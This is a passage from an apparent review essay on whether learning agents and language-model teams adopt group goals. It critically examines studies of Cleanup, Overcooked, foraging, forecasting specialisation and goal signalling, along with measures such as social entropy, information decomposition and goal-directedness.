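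In Commons Harvest, the untrained models did fairly well once they had the menu, eating about 77 apples, but they stripped all six patches by around step 200. Trained teams ate about 98 and still had two or three patches alive at step 400, with roughly two agents picking while the others waited. The study describes this as restraint with a nearly flat reward, but the team's total rose by 28 per cent. The agents that waited shared in that gain, so their restraint is not evidence that they adopted a group goal either.

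### Running each cook alone

In the same study, each member of the Overcooked pair could deliver soup alone in one kitchen. After training, the pair delivered about six soups per game there, up from almost none. The agents never passed each other anything. One chose to load onions about 69 per cent of the time, while the other chose to wait 72 per cent of the time.

When each agent worked alone, one delivered four soups and the other two. Their total of six is about what they delivered as a pair, so working together seems to have added little. This result fits less well with the study's description of one worker and one idler, because if the first agent had done all the work in the pair, it should have delivered about six soups alone. Either the second agent did more than its many waits suggest, or the first performed worse without it.

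In the kitchen where neither agent could deliver anything alone, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. Even a perfect cook would fail alone there, so we can learn little about the agents from their solo failure. The pair's score of about 7.6 soups is better evidence that they had learned to coordinate, because every soup required them to hand over ingredients. However, they learned to do so for a team reward.

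### Cleaning for one's own score

If a language model cleaned without a team reward, that would be stronger evidence of an adopted group goal. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in teams of five. The models received no training in the game, saw only their own scores and could not talk to one another. They kept notes over five trials of up to 400 steps each. In this version of Cleanup, they had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste.

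The researchers measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σs_i², where s_i is agent i's share of the work. If two agents each do half, the number is 2. In teams of copies of one model, this number fell over the trials for nearly every model. Total cleaning and rewards stayed high for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, which suggests specialisation. Both dropped for GPT-6-Sol and three other models, which suggests free-riding. One agent wrote that it could rely on the others to clean while it harvested. In Commons Harvest, every team eventually ate the last apple.

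Guo, Fang and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while two other models almost stopped. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning even after noticing that one teammate never did. The team ate more apples than any single-model team except the one made up of Claude Opus 5.5, but Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had in that team.

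This shows that cleaning for free-riders is worse than sharing the work, but not that the cleaner would have scored higher by free-riding too. If the river would have clogged without its work, cleaning may have been its highest-scoring choice, as it is for the lone cleaner in the two-agent game where cleaning sacrifices little reward. A researcher could test this by replaying the same games with that agent harvesting instead and comparing its scores.

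The model's behaviour in Commons Harvest looks more self-interested. It let apples regrow when it played with copies of itself, but stopped doing so in the mixed team, where it wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others." An agent trying to maximise how much the group ate would consider whether the apples had time to regrow, but not who ate them.

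## Foragers, competitors and goal-choosing pairs under individual rewards

Selfish agents in Cleanup and Commons Harvest tend to ruin a shared resource unless researchers change their rewards. In other environments, agents rewarded only for their own results can learn behaviour that looks social. Foragers crowd together, competitors specialise in different conditions, and pairs agree on what to do next.

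### Foragers that follow one another to food

Models of flocks and shoals usually include a social drive, by making each animal steer towards its neighbours or rewarding it for matching their movements. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026) left out this drive and rewarded agents only for the food they found themselves.

In the simulation, 50 agents search for 100 food targets in a square world 50 units wide. At each step, an agent moves one unit, either straight on or in a new random direction. It earns a reward of 1 when it comes within half a unit of a target, which then stays empty for a set time. Agents can see other agents but not food. Their vision is limited to a set distance and a cone that covers an eighth of a full circle, and they can tell whether an agent in view has recently eaten. Each agent learns its own policy over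 10,000 games of 5,000 steps, and the food moves to new places before every game.

Agents that could see only a short way found no more food than an agent trained alone without vision. They mostly walked straight, and turned more often after about as many steps as a target takes to refill. In runs where targets took 4 steps to refill, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once they could see about 6 units. They turned at every step until an agent that had just eaten came into view, then walked straight towards it. Constant turning suits an agent with such a narrow field of view because it looks in a new direction each time. The agents found more food this way and gathered in clusters.

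The researchers measured clustering with the Clark–Evans index, which divides the average distance between an agent and its nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the agents were placed at random. Values below 1 indicate clusters, and values above 1 indicate that the agents are more spread out than they would be by chance. With 25 agents in this world, the expected distance is 5 units, so an average of 2.5 would give an index of 0.5. Just before clusters appeared, the index rose above 1. At that visual range, agents often saw others that had not eaten recently, and they had learned to turn when they saw them.

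Whether clusters form also depends on how food is shared and how plentiful it is. Under the rule that the study calls cooperative, a target emptied by one agent still holds food for the others, whereas under the competitive rule it is empty for everyone. In the competitive case, following a successful agent helps only if the target refills before the follower arrives, so clusters form only when agents can see farther. Plentiful food also increases how far agents must see for clusters to form, because searching alone works well for longer. Near this threshold, the same trained policies led to clusters in some runs and scattered agents in others, depending on the starting positions.

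Muñoz-Gil and colleagues explain the switch by comparing how long each strategy takes, on average, to find the next target:

T_alone ≈ 1/(2rρ) · (1 − 0.64 r/τ)

T_follow ≈ 2/(πρ) · [ln(τ/λ) + ℓ/λ]

Here r is the radius of a target, ρ the number of targets per unit of area, and τ the refill time. The distance λ at which an agent can detect food through others is roughly its visual range, and ℓ is larger when following fails more often. With 100 targets, τ = 4 and ℓ = 8, searching alone takes about 23 steps. Following takes about 47 steps at a visual range of 3, 32 at 4, and 22 at 5. Agents should therefore start following at a range of just under 5, fairly close to the 6 in the simulation. However, the formulas assume much sparser food than this, and the researchers chose ℓ by hand. The researchers offer the model as an explanation of the mechanism, not an exact prediction.

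The clusters are incidental, because no agent is rewarded for what the others eat. The agents don't choose to share information either, since the simulation automatically marks any agent that has eaten. They also learned almost identical policies, so the groups have no roles. An observer who saw only the clusters might still conclude that the agents wanted company. Applying these results to real animals requires caution, partly because the agents could see only one another, so any use they made of vision had to be social.

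### Competitors in separate niches

Competition can instead make learners less alike. In an experiment from January 2026, eight learners competed to make predictions in six domains, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and city traffic. Each domain has several regimes. The cryptocurrency market, for example, can be rising, falling, moving sideways or volatile.

In every round, the environment draws a regime, and each learner picks one of five forecasting methods. For each regime, it keeps a separate record of how well each method has done. It draws a random estimate of each method's quality, with a wider spread for methods it knows little about, and uses the method with the highest estimate. A learner's score is the quality of its method in the current regime, plus random noise and a "niche bonus":

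bonus = λ(α_r − 1/R)

R is the number of regimes, and α_r is the learner's affinity for the current one. The affinities add up to 1 and start out equal. Only the learner with the highest score updates anything, so the losers cannot copy the winner. The winner becomes more confident in the method it used and shifts its affinities towards the current regime. With four regimes, a first win raises one affinity from 0.25 to about 0.33 and lowers the others to about 0.22.

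Early wins are mostly luck, but they compound. A learner that happens to win twice in a rising market knows more about which method works there, and is more likely to win the next time the market rises. The researchers measure the result with a specialisation index:

SI = 1 − H(α)/log R, where H(α) = −Σ α_r log α_r

The index is 0 if a learner has equal affinity for every regime and 1 if all its affinity is for one regime. Affinities of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06 give an index of 0.52.

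With the bonus set at λ = 0.3, the index averaged 0.75 over the six domains. It was 0.33 without the bonus and 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. The researchers conclude that competition causes specialisation and the bonus only speeds it up. The comparison with random learners supports some effect of competition, but more than half of the final index appears only with the bonus, which favours learners in the regimes where they have already won. The bonus works much like Jiang and Lu's reward for being recognisable.

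This specialisation is also limited. Learners don't choose which regime to compete in, and a specialist in rising markets still makes a forecast when the market falls. Without the bonus, its affinities only record which regimes it has won in and do not affect its behaviour.

The specialised populations performed 26.5 per cent better, on average, than uniform ones in which every learner always used the single best method. This does not show that dividing the work helped, because one learner could have gained about as much by switching methods to suit the regime. In the cryptocurrency example, if all four regimes are equally common, the best single method has an average quality of 0.625. A learner that used the best method for each regime would average 0.825, or 32 per cent more. The learners in the experiment can keep track of every regime, so any of them could do this. The researchers acknowledge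 that they did not compare their populations with a learner that always switched to the best method.

They compared their algorithm with three standard methods of multi-agent learning. Two of these, QMIX and a version of PPO for teams, train agents towards a shared objective. In the third, independent Q-learning, each agent separately learns the value of its actions. On the cryptocurrency data, their algorithm reached a specialisation index of 0.758, while none of the others exceeded 0.175.

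The comparison is unfair to the other methods. The index measures the affinities that the new algorithm adjusts directly, while the other methods had no reason to make learners differ. A low score means that the learners behaved alike, and they may still have forecast well. The other methods also had only 500 rounds to learn and no tuning for the task, whereas Yu and colleagues gave PPO millions of steps in StarCraft. QMIX and independent Q-learning had the same index to three decimal places in all four domains compared. Two different algorithms are unlikely to match so closely by chance, so there may be an error, or neither had learned much.

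The learners do not share a goal, since each tries to win rounds that the others then lose. Together they cover more regimes than identical learners would, but this coverage is incidental.

### Pairs that signal their goals

The foragers and forecasters could not choose what they were rewarded for. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) studies autotelic agents, each of which picks its own goal before each game and rewards itself for reaching it. If two such agents share a room, neither can reach a goal that requires both agents unless the other happens to help.

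The room in the experiment has six coloured landmarks along its walls. Each of the six individual goals requires an agent to reach one particular landmark, and each of the 15 cooperative goals requires an agent at each of two particular landmarks. Reaching a cooperative goal earns twice as much as reaching an individual one. Each agent earns reward only for its own goal and cannot see the other's goal or reward. If one agent has picked a cooperative goal and the other picks at random from all 21 goals, their goals match only one time in 21.

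The researchers call the share of training games in which both agents pursue the same cooperative goal *goal alignment*. To raise it without telling the agents what to pursue, they introduced the goal-coordination game, which takes place before each game in the room:

1. One agent, chosen at random, becomes the leader and draws a goal at random.
2. The leader sends one of 30 messages, none of which has a meaning at first.
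3. The follower picks its own goal on the basis of the message.
4. Both agents try to reach their goals, and each updates its expectations from its own reward.

Each agent stores these expectations in a table with a row for every goal and a column for every message. A leader chooses a message from the row for its goal, and a follower chooses a goal from the column for the message it receives. Both choose at random but strongly favour options with higher expected rewards, so a leader is about 20 times as likely to send a message with an expected reward of 0.8 as one with 0.7. After a batch of games, each agent moves each expectation it used a tenth of the way towards the average reward it received for that choice.

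Suppose the leader's goal is the white and purple landmarks, it sends message 7, and the follower happens to choose the same pair. If they reach it, both get a reward and strengthen the link between message 7 and that goal. If the follower had chosen the blue and green landmarks, it would probably have got nothing, and the link would have stayed weak.

Nisioti and colleagues compared this game with pairs that chose goals independently and with pairs to which a central program gave the same goal in half or all of the training games. They then tested every pair by giving both agents the same goal:

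| How agents got their goals in training | Average reward in the test |
|---|---|
| Each chose independently | 0.828 |
| Same goal in half of the games | 0.913 |
| Same goal in every game | 0.917 |
| Goal-coordination game | 0.914 |

The signalling pairs did about as well as those with central control, although they learned more slowly at first. But the test measures how well agents reach a goal that someone else has given them. The evidence that they can agree on a goal comes from their alignment during training, which rose to 100 per cent when the researchers removed the individual goals.

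Independent pairs did worse mainly because they had too little practice with feasible combinations of goals. Nisioti and colleagues checked this by showing each agent both goals. The agents learned to recognise infeasible combinations but performed no better. The check is not conclusive, because agents did somewhat better when only the part of the network that estimates future reward received both goals, so giving the policy the extra information may have made it harder to train. In a smaller room with only six goals, where independent agents' goals match more often, the independent pairs eventually caught up.

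Alignment also went together with a division of labour. Two agents with the same goal can still fail by walking to the same landmark. They can avoid this if, for example, one always takes the left landmark and leaves the right one to its partner. The researchers therefore measured how often an agent went to its preferred landmark of the two. Agents in independent pairs did so 72 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for pairs with the same goal in half of the games and 92 per cent for pairs that always had the same goal. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and could not see which way their partner was moving, so a fixed habit was easier than adapting during the game.

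Successful coordination does not prove that two agents understand a signal the same way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies do not check whether agents share an understanding as long as they coordinate. Nisioti and colleagues could check by comparing the leader's table with the follower's. The tables were almost identical by the middle of training, but some messages still meant different things to the two agents.

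Many of these mismatches were beneficial. In one run, where cooperative goals earned four times as much as individual ones, a leader signalled an individual goal of reaching one landmark. The follower then chose a cooperative goal that included that landmark and another. The leader went to the first landmark to meet its individual goal, while the follower went to the second and got the full cooperative reward. The researchers call this the "risky follower".

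The strategy can increase what the pair earns while reducing its alignment. In a room with three landmarks, where half the goals are cooperative and earn 1 and the rest earn ¼, two agents that always have the same goal can average at most 1.25 per game between them. If the follower successfully adds a cooperative goal whenever the leader has an individual one, they can average up to 1.625. Pairs using the goal-coordination game in this room earned more during training than centrally coordinated pairs could, so a low alignment score does not always mean poor teamwork.

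The risky follower also shows why alignment isn't evidence that the agents adopted a group goal, since they aligned when doing so increased their own reward. When the researchers increased the relative reward for cooperative goals, followers matched their leaders less often, because they could gain by choosing a cooperative goal of their own. When individual goals earned as much as cooperative ones, the pairs took longer to reach their best performance, because followers had less reason to choose goals that required a partner.

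The goal-choosing pairs, however, came closer to sharing a goal than the foragers or forecasters did. When both agents have the same cooperative goal, the same event rewards them both, so they have a team reward for that game. The designers wrote the possible goals and their rewards, but the agents learned how to arrive at the same goal. Signals like these could also have helped the two agents at the log by letting each predict whether its partner would lift.

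### Choosing from a menu and inventing a goal

The leader chose goals at random from a list of 21 fixed before training. The researchers also tried having agents favour goals on which their success rate was changing, a rough form of curiosity. This didn't help, because an agent's success at a cooperative goal depended so much on its partner's behaviour that estimates of the change were mostly noise.

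Agreeing on the white and purple landmarks is a much smaller step than this line of research ultimately aims for. According to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), autotelic agents should learn to represent and generate their own goals as well as pursue them. Two agents might invent a goal together by discovering that they can block a door with a table and then starting to do it on purpose, although nobody had listed that goal for them.

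Later work has made the tasks harder but has not taken that step. *Emergence of Collective Open-Ended Exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Bornemann, Nisioti and colleagues from the same research team, trained two agents with separate networks on a huge variety of tasks. The agents had to experiment to find out what each task required, such as which objects to combine. They learned to explore together and, after training on chains of three subtasks, could complete chains of six. But they received a joint reward for every completed subtask, so their group goal was assigned.

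A person also sets the agents' goal in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The goal is one desired outcome for the whole group, such as the place an ant-like robot should reach when four agents each control one of its legs. The agents learn which actions tend to lead to which collective outcomes, including ones they reached by accident, and can make progress before they have ever reached the goal. Nimonkar and colleagues report that the agents explored, specialised and took on different roles without any reward for doing so.

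Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, kept the agents' goals separate and asked whether a learner can tell when cooperation is worthwhile. In one of their games, an agent earns 1 if it and its partner both go to a corner that it values, or 0.2 if it goes to the centre alone. It gets a noisy clue about which corners its partner values. If they have no corner in common, the agent should go to the centre, but agents trained with ordinary PPO did so less than 30 per cent of the time and kept going to corners where the partner would never join them.

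The proposed method separates choosing a goal from learning how to reach it. In a harder fruit-collecting game, its agents pursued worthwhile goals more than 90 per cent of the time, but they still passed up some chances to cooperate. When the clue about the partner's goals was very noisy, agents that also learned to predict the partner's actions earned almost twice as much reward as those that did not. So an agent can learn something about its partner's goals by watching what the partner does.

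However, only one agent in each pair was learning, and it again chose from a fixed set of goals. Nisioti and colleagues suggested in 2022 that researchers let both the goals and the messages emerge during training, but none of these three later studies does so.

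## Measuring roles, joint structure and goals

Nisioti and colleagues could measure how often two agents had the same goal because every goal came from a list they had written. Most simulations have no such list, so researchers have to rely on behaviour. They can measure how much the agents differ and how well the agents' joint state predicts what happens next, but only a third measure, how the agents respond when the world changes, bears directly on goals.

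### How much the agents differ

Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, adapted Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty to groups of robots. If a share p_i of the agents belongs to behavioural type i, the group's simple social entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy of agent types is 0 when all agents behave alike. It grows with the number of types and with how evenly agents are spread across them. Two cleaners and two eaters have an entropy of 1 bit, while one cleaner and three eaters have 0.81 bits. The seven language models that learned Cleanup included three eaters, three cleaners and one agent that hardly moved, which gives 1.45 bits. Without the idle agent, the entropy would be only 1 bit, so an agent that may have contributed nothing makes the team look much more diverse.

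Simple social entropy treats two types as equally different whether they differ slightly or completely. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, instead measure a distance d(i, j) between every two agents. They give both agents' policies the same observations, collected while the team plays, and calculate how far apart the resulting action probabilities are. System Neural Diversity, or SND, is the average over all pairs of the n agents:

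SND = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs

Suppose the distance is 1 between a cleaner and an eater and 0 between two agents of the same type. With two cleaners and two eaters, four of the six pairs differ, so SND is 0.67. With four of each, 16 of the 28 pairs differ. SND falls to 0.57 because more agents now duplicate one another, while the entropy remains 1 bit.

SND compares how agents respond to the same observations, so it is 0 for agents that share a network and have no identifiers, even if one cleans and another eats because they stand in different places. Such agents can still divide work well. In one of Bettini and colleagues' tests, two robots carried an unevenly loaded bar through a gap. Robots with a shared network could infer from their observations how the load affected each robot, and did as well as robots with separate networks. The robots with separate networks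 performed better when the researchers added noise to the observations.

Neither measure distinguishes agents with different goals from agents that pursue the same goal in different ways. When Bettini and colleagues gave four agents different destinations as their individual goals, SND was high, and when all four had the same destination, it approached 0. But agents can also differ while sharing a goal, as in a team of cleaners and eaters that do different work for a team reward.

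We cannot tell from a team's diversity how its designers rewarded the agents either. Balch trained teams of four simulated soccer robots, each choosing among three behaviours, such as moving to the ball. When each robot was rewarded only for its own goals, all ten teams became four identical forwards, with an entropy of 0. These teams lost to a fixed opponent by about six points to four, while teams with a team reward won by the same score. The competing forecasters in the previous section also had individual rewards, but they became less alike.

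Both measures also describe the agents at one point in training, so a researcher needs repeated measurements to establish lasting roles.

### Information that no single agent carries

Measures of joint structure test whether a group's state predicts the future in a way that its members' separate states do not. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the next outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule). Seeing one coin gives 0 bits of information about the outcome, because 0 and 1 remain equally likely. Seeing both determines the outcome and so gives 1 bit. This bit is called synergy, meaning information that the agents' states give together but neither gives alone.

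If both agents instead hold copies of one coin, and the outcome equals that coin, each copy gives the whole bit. The two together still give only one bit, which is redundant. Information that only one agent carries is unique. *Partial information decomposition* splits what two agents' states X₁ and X₂ tell us about an outcome Y into these parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

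Here I stands for mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another. Calculating the information from each agent alone and from both together gives three equations for four unknown parts, so researchers have to define one part separately. A common choice sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). This makes redundancy 0 and synergy 1 for XOR, and redundancy 1 and synergy 0 for the copied coin. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains that other definitions exist and that some of the properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible. The number of parts grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more variables, so studies of larger groups need shortcuts.

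### A guessing game for ten language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies such shortcuts to groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents receive only "too high" or "too low" as feedback, without seeing one another's guesses or being told the size of the group.

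Identical agents usually fail at this task. Suppose ten agents need their guesses to sum to 263. If they all guess 26, the sum is 260, which is too low. If they all then guess 27, the sum is 270, which is too high. They succeed only if some guess differently from others, for example if three guess 27 and seven guess 26.

These agents adapt within a game because each prompt includes their earlier guesses and the feedback, but their weights stay fixed and they do not learn through reinforcement. Every agent's prompt also includes the goal of helping the group reach the number. The group goal is therefore assigned, although by an instruction rather than a reward.

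In preliminary experiments with 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent. At that rate, the odds for a group of 15 are about 37 per cent of those for a group of three. Riedl chose groups of ten for the main experiments because the task seemed hardest for groups of that size.

The main test of joint structure compares the group with the sum of its members:

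S = I(V_t; V_t+ℓ) − Σ I(X_k,t; V_t+ℓ), summed over the agents k

V_t is the group's error in round t, the sum of the guesses minus the target. X_k,t is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target, and ℓ is the number of rounds ahead, which was 1 in the main analysis. A positive S means that the group's current error contains more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when the information from each guess is measured separately and added up.

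Redundancy can greatly reduce a group's score, S. If ten agents always make the same guess and alternate between too high and too low, the group's error gives 1 bit of information about its next error. Each agent's guess gives the same bit, so S is 1 − 10 = −9. A group with some synergy can therefore still have a negative score.

But a positive score doesn't require the agents to take account of one another. Suppose three agents each guess high or low at random, and the group's sum is too high if at least two guess high and too low otherwise. All three then obey the feedback, so the group's error always reverses. Over many such groups, the first error predicts the second perfectly and gives 1 bit. Each agent's first guess matches the majority three times in four and gives only 0.19 bits, or 0.57 bits summed over the three agents. S is therefore 1 − 0.57 = 0.43, although each agent only obeyed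 a signal that depended on the total.

Riedl also used tests on smaller sets of agents. The pairwise test estimates how much synergy two agents' current guesses have about both agents' next guesses, and takes the median over all 45 pairs. The triplet test measures I₃, the information that three agents' guesses give about the group's next error. It then subtracts the information from the best pair among them:

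G₃ = I₃ − max(I₂)

A high I₃ can come from agents that all do the same thing. Only a positive G₃ indicates that the third agent adds something.

To find out where any structure comes from, Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One control swaps guesses among the agents within each round. This preserves the group's sum but removes consistent differences between agents, such as one always guessing high, so structure that depends on lasting identities should disappear. The other control reorders the rounds to disrupt how the agents adapt to one another over time. In the version the appendix describes, short blocks of rounds move together for all agents, so guesses from the same round stay together.

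Comparison with shuffled data also helps correct for bias from small samples. Even if each guess counts only as high or low, the pairwise test has to estimate the frequencies of 16 combinations, four for the current round times four for the next. A game of 15 rounds contains only 14 transitions, and with so little data, chance patterns tend to inflate the estimates of information. Riedl therefore smoothed the frequencies and subtracted the typical score of the shuffled games. Game length is another difficulty, because successful groups stop early while struggling groups have more time to develop patterns.

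### Thinking about others

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what others might guess.

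| | Plain | Persona | Persona and "think about others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group compared with members (S), p-value | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplet information (I₃), p-value | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A small p-value means that the corrected scores would be unlikely to be so far above zero by chance. All three conditions pass the main test, but the evidence comes from small shifts across many groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5 per cent expected by chance. The test can therefore suggest that such groups tend to have joint structure, but it would rarely identify a particular group that has it.

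Agents told to think about others had the highest triplet information and the least evidence of synergy. Their G₃ was about zero, so a third agent added almost no information beyond the best pair. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned loose collections of agents into integrated, goal-directed groups. The groups' behaviour did become more predictable from a few members, but the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions.

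The third prompt also included instructions to do much of what the study then measured. Agents were told to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group. One agent followed these instructions, writing that its guess of 8 would cover the lower part if others picked 9 or 10. This is evidence that a prompt can produce complementary behaviour, but not that agents develop it unprompted.

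The synergy findings also depend on the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed a steady trend over time, the plain and persona groups passed the pairwise test and the "think about others" groups failed. With a different baseline, built from simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint, only the "think about others" groups passed. Riedl considers this baseline stricter because it removes patterns that arise when agents independently follow the same feedback.

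Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups did better when they had both. Riedl and Rosas interpret the redundancy as alignment on a goal and the synergy as complementary roles. This interpretation goes beyond what they measured, because their redundancy is the overlap in the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses. Agents that respond to the same "too high" feedback will overlap in this way whatever their goals are.

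Lasting differences between agents did not guarantee success either. Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. In 86 per cent of its plain groups, agents differed significantly in how high they guessed or in how their guesses changed over the game, but only 11 per cent of these groups found the number. Most of the model's groups alternated between guessing too high and too low.

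A perfect division of labour can have no synergy. If one agent always cleans the river and the other always eats, their social entropy is 1 bit and their roles never change. But because nothing varies, the current round adds no information about the next, and every term in S is zero. Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought and can arise in simple systems, such as the spread of a contagion.

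### Would the group act differently?

A researcher can connect behaviour with a goal by changing what the behaviour achieves. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The 2025 forum post about Softmax quoted this definition.

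The main example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse moves the way it chooses three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so by choosing right the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that wants cheese should learn to choose left. It should also learn to choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip three times in four, since slipping would then carry it to the right.

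The same method can separate ends from means. The experimenter can make the chance of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

According to Kenton and colleagues, a trained reinforcement-learning policy generally does not count as an agent by this definition, because its weights are fixed and it cannot adapt. The training process does count, since it would have produced a different policy in a different world. They make the same point about a thermostat, which would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

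This affects what we learn from changing the payoffs at the river. If we retrain the agents after the change, we test the learning process and the rewards it follows, whereas if we keep the trained policies fixed, we see only how they behave under payoffs they were not trained on. With fixed policies, a cleaner may keep cleaning after its reward drops because it is no longer learning.

We can apply the test to a group by treating the two agents and their training as one system. With individual rewards, the pair splits the work when the penalty for cleaning is small (a lone cleaner gets 1) but not when it is large (a lone cleaner gets −1). The pair adapts, so it behaves like an agent in this sense, but it follows the potential Φ rather than the group's total reward. A pair with a team reward would keep one cleaner in both games.

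The procedure of Kenton and colleagues can also misidentify agents in teams. When a robot assists a person and both want the same outcome, it wrongly attributes all their decisions to a single agent. It would presumably do the same for any group with a team reward, so a finding that the group is one agent would show only that the designer gave every member the same reward.

The answer also depends on which variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in the actor-critic when they model all of its parts, and one when they keep only the action, its result and the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues add the condition that the simple model must preserve the causal relationships in the detailed one. So a group that we describe as a single agent should respond to interventions as that description predicts.

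### Scoring a goal

The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well a proposed goal predicts behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, starts from a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every average value of U that the system could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents that pursue U with different degrees of skill. The score is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting one, compared with guessing at random:

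MEG = max E[log π_U(a | s) − log(1/|A|)]

Here π_U(a | s) is the probability that the model policy gives to the action a taken in situation s, and |A| is the number of possible actions.

If a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The model's average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. So does one that always walks away, because it avoids the cheese too reliably for that to be chance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give scores for avoidance a minus sign, as the table below does.

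We can score the pair at the river by treating its behaviour as one choice among four joint actions, so the maximum score is log 4, or 1.39. The table compares three goals that an observer might ascribe to the pair.

| Proposed goal | Cheap cleaning, individual rewards: A cleans, B eats | Costly cleaning, individual rewards: both eat | Costly cleaning, team reward: A cleans, B eats |
|---|---|---|---|
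| B's own reward | 1.39 | −0.17 | 1.39 |
| Potential Φ of the individual rewards | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| Group total | 0.69 | −1.39 | 0.69 |

In the first game, the group total and Φ both score only half as well as possible, because they predict that exactly one agent will clean but not which one. The best explanation of the pair's behaviour is that both agents want to feed B. That goal predicts the joint action exactly, although A cleans only for its own reward.

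Penalizing cleaning separates the explanations. If the agents have individual rewards, only Φ has a positive score in both games. The group total now gets the lowest possible score, because the agents have settled on the worst joint action for the group. With a team reward, the total still scores 0.69, but "feed B" scores higher so far.

Retraining from new random weights resolves this. In some runs B will become the cleaner and lose reward by cleaning. "Feed B" then scores −1.39, while the group total stays at 0.69. If only one trained group is scored, an accident of training can look like the group's goal.

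MacDermott and colleagues describe other limits of the measure. A score depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks of testing. Any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so a cleaner would get the maximum score for the goal of cleaning. The measure also requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings of a group's behaviour are not enough.

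A goal that is easy to achieve scores low even when it is the agent's true goal. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the destination, and the score for the actual reward fell. More policies now did well on that reward, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. Likewise, if a group does well almost regardless of what its agents do, its success is little evidence of their goals.

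The measure also cannot reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. So if an agent's work affects the apple harvest only by keeping the river clean, some goal about the river will always fit at least as well as any goal about apples. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help distinguish true goals from ones that only fit familiar situations.

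### Three cleaners that look the same

Suppose an agent cleans the river that is easier to clean every day while its partner eats. It may clean out of habit, to increase its own reward, or to increase the group's total reward. All three explanations fit the behaviour equally well, and the agent's role is stable under each. We can distinguish them by changing one thing at a time, provided the agent can notice the change and adapt to it.

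| Change | Cleans from habit | Pursues its own reward | Pursues the group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone cleaner gets −1 instead of 1 | keeps cleaning | stops | keeps cleaning |
| Clean water now spoils the partner's apples | keeps cleaning | keeps cleaning | stops |
| A new partner always cleans | keeps cleaning | starts eating | starts eating |

In the first two rows, the partner keeps eating. After the first change, the pair still earns 3 if the agent cleans and 0 if it doesn't, so only an agent that follows its own reward should stop. For the second change, suppose the partner's reward for eating when the river is clean falls from 4 to −3, while the cleaner still gets 1. An agent that stops cleaning then gives up 1 to spare its partner a loss of 3, which raises the pair's total from −2 to 0.

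Swapping partners shows whether an agent adapts its role to what others do. It does not separate selfish from group-minded agents here, because starting to eat is best for both the agent and the pair. The test is more informative when cleaning lowers the cleaner's own reward. If we then pair two eaters from different groups, they will both keep eating if they are selfish, but at least one should start cleaning if they pursue the pair's total reward. The agent should not meet its new partner again, so that it cannot expect the partner to clean in return.

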